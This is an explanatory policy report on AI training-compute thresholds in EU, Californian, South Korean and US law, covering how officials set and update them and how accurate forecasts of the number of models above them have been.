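# Standards for government forecasts behind AI compute and capability thresholds

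## What are AI thresholds, and where does a government forecast come in?

An AI threshold is a line in a law or policy that determines which AI models carry extra duties. The European Union's AI Act has one for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. A company whose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Below that line the duties are much lighter. Because AI changes quickly, officials who draw or move such a line need a forecast, written down or not, of how large future models will be and what smaller ones will be able to do.

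### What the lines measure

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. People easily confuse FLOP, which counts total work, with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a chip that AI developers use. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 53,000 of them would need a week.

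Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its many internal numbers using a large body of data. Sources disagree about which operations to count. Developers first train a model in one long run on general data (pre-training), then refine it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A recital to the EU Act counts all of this, along with the compute used to make artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and partly to avoid re-measuring every refined version. The first reason is probably out of date. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning has grown in relative importance, as has the compute a finished model uses to work out each answer. Two officials who both forecast "training compute" may therefore be forecasting different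 quantities, unless each states what the count includes.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds in general as simple rules that compare a quantity with a set value and call for closer scrutiny of whatever lies above it. Lawmakers have long used them. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision than smaller ones.

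A capability threshold applies the same rule to a model's test results. It might be a certain success rate at finding weaknesses in software, on the reasoning that a model above that rate could help an attacker. Companies use capability thresholds more than legislators do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which crossing one triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, while regulators have used compute as a proxy.

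### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers use operations, which are harmless in themselves, to estimate a model's ability, and use ability to estimate its danger. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute lowers a model's error on its training task, in a regular pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable model and will rely on it for more tasks. All of these relationships are imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

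The main argument for using training compute anyway is that it can be known early. A developer can work it out before training begins from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good commercial reasons to do so because large runs are expensive. Nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is over, or count its users until it is on the market. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a legal duty about how to handle training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applied.

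Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. Developers can't easily cheat on it, because training the same design with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also rises roughly in line with spending. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions about chip rental, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, before staff and experiments, so a high threshold excludes students and most small companies. Capability tests do worse on nearly all these counts. Proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and developers can choose the tests that suit them.

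For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute first to decide which models get a closer look, then capability tests to decide what their developers must do. Bommasani and colleagues more reluctantly reach a similar view, that if lawmakers use compute thresholds at all, they should use them for low-effort screening. The EU Act leaves some room for this approach. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

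Critics think compute thresholds are unsound even as a first filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Hooker's argument that the link between compute and risk is so uncertain and changes so fast that a hard-coded number is shortsighted. It also notes that a developer can keep a capable model under the threshold by letting it spend more compute on each answer, or by training it through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), by Erben, Negele and colleagues, is an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. They accept that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, but find no better measure before deployment. That seems fair, because compute is only loosely tied to risk but the alternatives become available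 too late. It also means that every compute threshold already rests on an unstated forecast that the scaling pattern of past years will continue.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a legislature sets a statutory threshold of 10^26 operations when the largest training run has used 10^25. The threshold covers only models bigger than any yet built, as the legislature intended. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of about four to five times a year in the training compute of leading models over the past decade. If that growth continues at 4.5 times a year, the largest run reaches the threshold after about a year and a half (log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.53). After three years the largest run uses about 9 × 10^26 operations, and the statute covers models that several companies routinely build.

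In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no official report of a model trained with 10^26 operations. By April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted two public models above that level and about 30 above the EU threshold of 10^25. They expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, each with 90% probability. Cheaper chips also raise these numbers, since more companies can then afford a training run of a given size.

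Meanwhile, a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and it rises as researchers find better designs and training methods. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a model sits exactly on the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer could match it a year and a half later with about 1.9 × 10^25 operations at the low estimate, or about 2.2 × 10^23 at the high estimate. The new model would be as capable as the old one but fall outside the law. An official who wanted to lower the threshold to keep up would have to choose between roughly a fifth and a five-hundredth of the original number.

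Growth in the size of training runs is a reason to raise a compute threshold, and better methods are a reason to lower it. Which reason should prevail depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, so it would have to rise with the largest runs. A government that fears one particular ability becoming available to anyone, such as help with a biological weapon, has reason to lower the threshold, and needs a forecast of efficiency more than one of scale.

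Even then, Heim and Koessler point out that the efficiency figure gives only the fastest rate at which the threshold might need to fall. It may not need to fall that fast if society gets better at defending itself, because a given capability would then do less harm. A lower threshold would also cover academics and small firms, which would raise the cost of supervision. Forecasts can't settle these trade-offs, and a bad forecast can hide them.

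### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and counts

Officials and their advisers use several kinds of number about AI's growth, and a reader needs to know which kind is on the page.

A count of how many models exceed 10^25 today describes current models, but it is still partly an estimate because few developers publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models, found some of the large ones indirectly, by looking for scores on standard tests that matched those of models already known to have passed 10^25.

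A projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, and it can require many of them, as Kumar and Manning's work shows. They averaged two yearly growth rates for AI compute, 6.3 times from the historical record and 3.4 times from another analyst's detailed breakdown. They weighted the lower rate three times as heavily as the higher one, which gave about 4.1 times. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training public models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They also assumed that the split of that training compute between large and small models would follow its pattern from 2017 to 2023.

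A projection becomes a forecast when its author endorses the assumptions and states what will happen, with or without a probability. The forecast is official when its author is a public body. A scenario is a weaker claim than a projection or a forecast. It describes one way things could go, such as developers moving most of their spending from training models to running them, and a regulator can use it to check whether a threshold would still work in that case.

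The labels matter when the number turns out wrong. Events can prove a forecast false, but a projection whose assumptions failed was, strictly, never false, and an agency could use that as an excuse after treating the number as a prediction. Forecasts of how many models a threshold will cover have another problem, because they usually assume that nobody will move the threshold. Kumar and Manning warn that both the EU and the American authorities had the power to move theirs. A forecast of 165 regulated models might miss by a hundred only because officials read it and raised the threshold.

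### Where a forecast enters

Lawmakers can use a forecast to choose the initial threshold, and officials can use one to decide whether to change it. A rule can also make a duty depend on the forecast itself, and a regulator can use a forecast to plan its staffing.

Governments have already relied on forecasts to set thresholds, whether or not they said so. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had reached that level, so the choice of it relied on expectations about future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered a handful of models by mid-2024. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator might leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten, because later refinement can make a model much more capable than its pre-training compute suggests. Choosing the size of that margin requires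 a forecast of how much refinement will add.

Article 51(3) of the EU Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art", taking account of algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. The Commission may also add other indicators. Bommasani and colleagues would go further and ensure that officials can replace the metric altogether. The power to update thresholds does not oblige anyone to forecast, and the Commission could in principle act on measurements alone. But amendments take time, and training runs keep growing in the meantime. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold in the year between drafting a new threshold and applying it, a threshold that matched the largest run at the start will be less than a quarter of the largest run at the end.

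A forecast-based trigger takes effect once the forecast is published, without any further decision by an official. For example, a law might raise the reporting threshold tenfold whenever an agency forecasts that more than 50 models will cross it in the following year. The EU Act and the former US order instead set a fixed number and included a power to update it. For AI, forecast-based triggers remain a proposal.

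Two existing ideas resemble a threshold based on a government forecast. A frontier-relative threshold is a fraction of the largest training run so far, so it updates automatically, but it is based on a measurement instead of a forecast. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks when its model crosses the compute threshold or is going to cross it. That duty can depend on a prediction, but the company makes the prediction about its own training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that notification should be due when the developer commits resources to pre-training, and they want more clarity on how certain the developer must be by then.

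A regulator can use forecasts to plan its staffing without a special clause in a statute. Kumar and Manning warn that governments that underestimate the number of models above their thresholds may fail to build the capacity to enforce their own rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before it was due to gain the power, on 2 August 2026, to demand access to the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU threshold, or between four and five for each of those 36 people. The comparison is rough, since models not offered in Europe fall outside the Act and the unit may grow, but planning staff requires this kind of estimate several years ahead.

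Once a government uses a forecast in any of these ways, the companies and citizens it affects can reasonably demand three things of the officials who rely on it. The first is disclosure of the data, the assumptions and the uncertainty. The second is that someone with no stake in the result review the method before officials use the forecast. The third is accountability, meaning a later comparison with events and some consequence if the forecast was badly off. Kumar and Manning are private researchers whose forecast binds nobody, but they publish their three-to-one weighting, call it subjective and show the results under other weightings. At the end of 2028 anyone will be able to check their range against Epoch AI's count.

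## What do AI laws require officials to publish when they change a threshold?

Kumar and Manning chose to publish their weights and assumptions. Officials who change a legal threshold only have to publish what the law requires, which differs between laws. To compare the laws, we can ask who may change a threshold, what evidence they must use, whom they must consult, what reasons they must publish, and what deadline they must meet.

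### The European Union

The EU AI Act places stricter duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. These are harder to measure than compute, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold has to keep up with the leading models to remain a useful proxy, and Article 51(3) makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for updating it. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a type of regulation that it can make on its own within limits that the EU's legislators have set.

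Article 51(3) mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which can push the threshold in opposite directions, but it does not specify how to weigh them, what data to use or how far ahead to look. A recital, which explains the Act but is not binding, adds that the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) should consult scientists, industry and civil society.

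Most of the rules on consultation and reasons come from outside the article. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions commits it to gather expertise more widely. The EU treaties require every legal act to state its reasons, so the Commission would have to give some explanation for a new threshold. For general measures, however, EU courts have long accepted a description of the overall situation and the aims as sufficient. The Commission could probably meet that standard by writing that training runs have grown and that the old number covers too many models, without publishing the growth rate it had assumed.

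Once the Commission adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend that to six. They can block the new number but can't substitute another. At the growth rate Kumar and Manning cite, about 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run would grow by nearly half in three months and more than double in six.

The Act sets no date by which the Commission must review the compute threshold. This was a choice, because Article 112 requires yearly reviews of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The only deadline for the threshold is the expiry of the Commission's power to change it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, restates that this power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or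 the Council opposes it. The Commission must report on its delegated powers at least nine months before the five years end, so by about the start of November 2028. That report could discuss the threshold but is not required to.

The legislators could also have changed the number themselves in the omnibus. It delays the rules for high-risk systems, bans some uses and rewrites parts of Article 97, but none of its 43 amendments changes Articles 51, 52 or 90, or Annex XIII, which contain the classification rules. Perhaps the legislators considered the number the Commission's responsibility.

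Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate a single model below 10^25 FLOP for the stricter duties without changing the threshold. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the model and its training data, its test results, its level of autonomy and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Article 90 requires the panel to give the facts and reasons behind an alert. The Commission must keep a public list of the models that carry the stricter duties, subject to trade secrets, but it need not publish why each one is listed. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after its designation. This power is the closest the EU comes to a capability threshold, and it relies on tests and market data about existing models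 rather than forecasts.

The Commission has explained one of its compute figures. In guidelines published in July 2025 after a public consultation, it gave 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. It explained that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large body of data, which readers can check. Because the figure is only in guidelines, the Commission can revise it without waiting for Parliament or the Council. The explanation covers models of the time and includes no estimate of how they would change.

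### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

In an April comment piece, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) called the EU's threshold outdated and expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months. He wrote that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The argument for raising the threshold rests on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. A model that trails far behind the leaders does not have them, even if its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would be wrong about that model. Its provider can contest the presumption, but Article 52 exempts a model only "exceptionally", because of its specific characteristics. If most models just above the threshold are ordinary, most of their providers would have to argue for an exception, and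 the AI Office would have to review every case. The evaluation unit had 36 people last summer, according to Stan, so these reviews could use up a lot of the time available for the models that worry people most.

Bertuzzi points to the first of two decent replies when he describes a conflict between adaptable rules and legal predictability. A company plans a large training run many months ahead and wants to know which duties will apply when the run ends. A threshold that changes every year makes those duties harder to predict, even when it changes in the company's favour.

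The second reply, which is about danger, is stronger. The lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* is that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, more than any model was then known to have used. A model at the threshold today is probably more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they set it. If they were afraid of what those models could do, the threshold should stay where it is or come down.

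The Act's text suggests that the stricter duties are meant to cover the most advanced models, since it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison and requires the Commission to keep up with the state of the art. But its definition of systemic risk also includes harm to public health and safety, and a model's potential for such harm does not shrink when a rival builds a bigger one.

During the debate, the Commission had no duty to explain why it was leaving the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The treaty requires it to give reasons for acts it adopts, and it had adopted none. When a regulator gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it thinks the threshold is still right, is undecided or is too busy to review it.

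### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires officials to report every year, whether or not they want a change, but they can't change the thresholds themselves. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also covers developers that have started a training run and intend to exceed that amount. All these developers must publish a basic report on each new model. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

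Earlier California proposals would have given officials more power. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. The first versions of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of that power among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature replaced it with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, whose recommendations the legislature is free to ignore.

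The California Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" and advise the legislature on any changes to the law's three main definitions, which determine what counts as a frontier model, who counts as a developer of one and which of those developers count as large. It has reproduced the statute's list of five matters it must weigh. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and match a federal definition as far as that fits the purposes of the act. It must take account of input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to work out, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

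These last three tests conflict with the department's main task. The definition is supposed to pick out models "at the frontier", which depends on how they compare with everyone else's. A developer can't know early, or work out simply, whether its next model will be near the frontier, because its competitors keep their plans secret. A fixed number does far better on all three tests, but it goes out of date, and setting one that will stay right until the next update requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is moving. The statute has therefore pushed the department towards a threshold that requires forecasting, though it doesn't mention forecasts.

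The schedule makes this worse because the department would review only public input that arrived before 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, it gets about 2.4 times bigger in those seven months. The legislature then has to pass a bill, and a California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then the comments would be 19 months old and the largest run about 11 times bigger than in June 2026. If the department recommended a threshold suited to the largest runs of June 2026, it would be about ten times too low on the day it took effect, unless growth slowed or the legislature used its faster procedure for urgent bills.

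The report must go to the legislature, but the statute does not specify what reasoning or data it must contain. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports owed to the legislature, showed no filing as of 7 August 2026, nearly five months before the deadline. The register has space for a link to each report. The department's privacy notice also allows it to publish the comments it received, with the senders' names, but does not promise that it will.

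*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also notes that, because the evidence changes so fast, rules made too early may lock in the wrong policy and rules made too late leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease that problem by producing more evidence, but it requires little from the officials who advise on the threshold and much more from developers.

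In November 2026 the state put forward a second set of ideas. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) credits them to the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Two of them affect thresholds. The state would set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, so 10^26 FLOP would no longer be the threshold for regulation. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

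CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reports a further recommendation that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute, because a company could use a lot of computing power to have AI systems run experiments and still train a fairly small model at the end. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast commentary that supports the plan, Wiblin describes the proposed limit as a cap on the computing power a company can devote to AI doing AI research. Such a cap would be another compute threshold that somebody would have to set, justify and update. For now, these are recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

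### New York, Illinois and South Korea

Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. In *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, Tam reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Each state sets its own threshold, so if California's legislature changed its 10^26 threshold, a developer could be covered in one state but not another, and would have to ask each state's officials separately for the reason.

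South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce risks when a system's training compute passes a threshold that the government sets by presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, with some further conditions. The government can change a decree without a vote in parliament, which makes the threshold quicker to change than California's, but it normally has to publish the draft and allow at least 40 days for comment. The act does not specify what evidence should support a new threshold or how often anyone should reconsider it.

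### The United States government

Federal officials have twice had the power to update a compute threshold for AI models, and both times the policy ended before they used it. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies had to report, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. It did not require the secretary to publish evidence or reasons. Until the secretary issued a definition, the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26 and took public comments for a month. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule.

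The same bureau issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, mainly to control exports of advanced chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, but a closed model was exempt if it was less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. The exemption adjusted automatically as better open models were released, so this was a kind of frontier-relative threshold that needed no forecast to stay current. The bureau published a long explanation with the rule and invited comments afterwards. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

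Federal policy has been voluntary since then. Tam describes two examples, a framework under which the government evaluates models for cybersecurity risks and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. Neither is binding, so neither has a legal procedure for changing which models it covers. Several bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none had become law by late November.

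A bill that circulated in October 2026 uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If Congress passed it, California's Department of Technology would find two of SB 53's requirements hard to reconcile. The department must match a federal definition as far as that fits the act's purposes, and it must also make sure that the definition picks out models at the frontier. Matching the federal number would lower California's threshold tenfold while the largest training runs were growing.

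### The Pentagon's steering committee

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the yearly defence act, is the only federal statute here that refers to a forecast, and it sets no threshold. It told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. One of the committee's six tasks is to analyse, over several time horizons, the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and related technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The committee must also consider how much infrastructure the military will need. Its report to the congressional defence committees is due by 31 January 2027. The unclassified part must be public, and a classified annex is allowed.

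The wording doesn't specify whose forecast this is. The committee could make its own, or comment on one from a company, a think tank or an intelligence agency. The committee need not state probabilities, give an error range or say how earlier forecasts turned out. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes the section in a sentence about strategy, technology and resources that doesn't mention the forecast, a fair indication that the forecast is a small part of the task.

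Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, doubt that the committee will have much capacity. Its members are senior officials with full schedules, and Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that it existed. Basumallik and colleagues add that this need not be a bad sign, since the Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee, and that a senator had already asked for a briefing. The committee closes at the end of 2027 and owes Congress no second report, so nobody is required to check in 2028 or 2030 whether the forecast was right.

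### Forecasts, error ranges and past errors

The table gives the answers to the five questions for the measures whose procedures appear above.

| Measure | Who may change the line | Evidence | Consultation | Published reasons | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (10^25) | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it | Technological developments, such as algorithms and hardware | Experts from member states | Yes, under the EU treaties, with little set content | None |
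| California SB 53 (10^26) | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Recent evidence, plus five listed matters | Academics, industry, open-source developers, government bodies | A report to the legislature, with no set reasoning | Advice by 1 January 2027, then yearly; none for the legislature |
| South Korea's framework act (10^26) | The government, by decree | None specified in the act | Public comment on the draft, normally 40 days or more | The draft and its purpose | None |
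| US Executive Order 14110 (10^26; revoked 2025) | Secretary of Commerce | None specified | Three other departments and the intelligence director | None specified | "Regular" updates |
| US diffusion rule (10^26; abandoned 2025) | Bureau of Industry and Security | Strength of the best open model, for the automatic exemption | Public comment after publication | An explanation with the rule | None |
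| US defence act, section 1535 (no line) | Nobody | "Forecasted trajectory" of AI | None required | Unclassified part of the report | 31 January 2027 |

None of the five measures with a threshold requires officials to make a forecast before they set or change it. Section 1535, the sixth measure, requires an analysis of a forecast, but for a different purpose. None of the six requires an error range or a record of past errors. An official could follow every rule in the table while relying on a badly wrong growth estimate, and would not have to disclose that estimate.

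California comes closest to creating a record of forecasts, though not by design. Its register lists a due date every January up to 2039, so thirteen dated reports could accumulate there. If each report included an estimate of the largest training run expected by the following January, anyone could compare the reports to see how accurate the department's estimates had been. SB 53 does not require such estimates, but it does not prevent the department from publishing them.

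## How accurate have forecasts of AI compute and capability been?

If a law required officials to publish an error range, they would need to know how far off earlier forecasts were. The record is short, because detailed forecasts of model counts date only from 2025. Forecasters have done well on spending, fairly well on computing power, and worse on what AI models can do, which many experts underestimated. Forecasts of how many models will pass a legal threshold are hard to judge because the companies that train the largest models have stopped publishing the figures needed to count them.

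### How Kumar and Manning counted future models

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast estimates how many models a threshold will cover, which is what a regulator wants to know. They fitted Epoch AI's records of notable models released from 2017 to 2023, then estimated how much compute would go into training in each year to 2028. They divided each year's total among models of different sizes and counted the simulated models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They repeated this many times under varying assumptions to get a range.

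The yearly total depends mostly on the growth rate. Kumar and Manning combined growth rates of 3.4 and 6.3 times a year into an estimate of about 4.1. They got the lower rate by multiplying the growth in the world's stock of AI computing power, 2.25 times a year, by a factor of about 1.5 to account for leading developers taking a larger share of it.

The choice between growth rates of 3.4 and 6.3 times a year changes a one-year forecast less than twofold, but a three-year forecast 6.4-fold. Over three years, compute grows about 39-fold at the lower rate, 69-fold at the blended rate and 250-fold at the higher rate. That difference is large, given that the EU's and California's thresholds are only a factor of ten apart. The assumption that 40% of AI compute goes to training public models matters less. If the true share were 20%, the forecast would run about six months late, because compute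 growing 4.1-fold a year doubles in roughly that time.

One study forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. It also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, as a frontier-relative threshold would. The median forecast for that count was steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

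That steadiness is attractive to a regulator who has to hire staff, but it comes largely from assuming that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023, which they may not. A change in that division would affect the count, but growth alone hardly does. If every training run becomes four times larger, so does the largest one, and the same number of models stay within a factor of ten of it.

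### Epoch AI's forecast, by a different route

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying spending on the computing cluster, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It then projected how many notable models developers would release and how many would use nearly as much compute as the largest.

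In its middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from 10 by 2026 to about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. That implies roughly 140 models at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. The two forecasts agree well enough for most purposes, but both teams used the same database, so any errors in it would affect both.

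The forecasts agree less about models near the frontier. Epoch AI also counted models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and expected their number to grow 11% a year, reaching 11 in 2030. That growth rate implies about 7 in 2025 and 9 in 2028, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's figure. Epoch AI's cautious scenario had 3 in 2030, and its aggressive one had 56. With a frontier-relative threshold, officials don't have to forecast compute growth, but they still have to guess how many companies will keep up with the leader.

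Forecasts of how many models exceed a fixed threshold are similarly uncertain soon after the largest runs pass it. For the start of 2027, less than two years after the forecast, the cautious scenario gave about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP and the aggressive scenario gave about 80. Epoch AI found that the early counts depended most on how many developers stay near the frontier. The total number of models matters more later, when the threshold is far below the largest run. The speed of chip improvement and the length of training runs made little difference at any point.

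Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Given data only up to 2022, the method predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four compute levels. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3 and other large language models, the average error was 8.5. Developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so an error of five would be tolerable at that level, but it would make the forecast nearly useless at a level that only a handful of models reach. The test extrapolated the past trend in training compute directly, so it did not check the new forecast's assumptions about investment.

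### Why published counts differ

Nobody can compare either forecast with a full count for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 ends in mid-2025 with 33 models, close to the roughly 30 that Kumar and Manning had counted in April. If releases continued at the 2024 pace of two a month, the total would rise from 33 in June 2025 to about 117 by the end of 2028. The bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, 103, is below that total, so reaching it would require no increase in the pace of releases.

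The figure of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI labeled its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. For eight of those ten, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number but judged that they had probably passed the threshold. It also listed 22 more models that it thought were below 10^25 but could not rule out. A regulator could therefore defend any count from well under 33 up to 55 using the same evidence.

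When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It fits a curve linking scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate compute for the others. To test the method, it hid each known figure in turn and estimated it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates no higher than 2.2 × 10^25, so errors of typical size could move several of them across the threshold.

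Counts also differ because people count different things:

- Epoch AI's forecast treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. EU guidelines treat a modified model as a separate one if the modification used more than a third of the original compute.
- Its forecasts cover notable models, a label that depends on things like citations, number of users and training cost. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 were notable.
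- Its list of 33 included Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model that was still in training.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data by a Stanford University institute, uses Epoch AI's database and warns that its totals for past years may not match those in earlier editions, because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. These changes make it hard to judge one of Epoch AI's forecasts. Its middle scenario assumed that the yearly number of notable models with compute estimates would grow by 18%, but Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025, slightly fewer than for 2024. The forecast may have been too high, or Epoch AI may not have found all of the year's models yet, which is how it had explained an earlier dip.

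The number of companies may matter more to a regulator than the number of models, because the duties fall on companies. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. That could hold even if the number of models goes into the hundreds, since a few firms release so many. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. Neither 2025 forecast predicted the number of companies, and Epoch AI listed it as future work.

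### What developers no longer disclose

Training compute can be calculated directly by multiplying the number and speed of the chips by the length of the run, or from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Both methods need figures that leading developers now keep private. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Stanford HAI also says that its comparison of American and Chinese training compute cannot be fully confirmed for recent years because American developers have not directly reported theirs.

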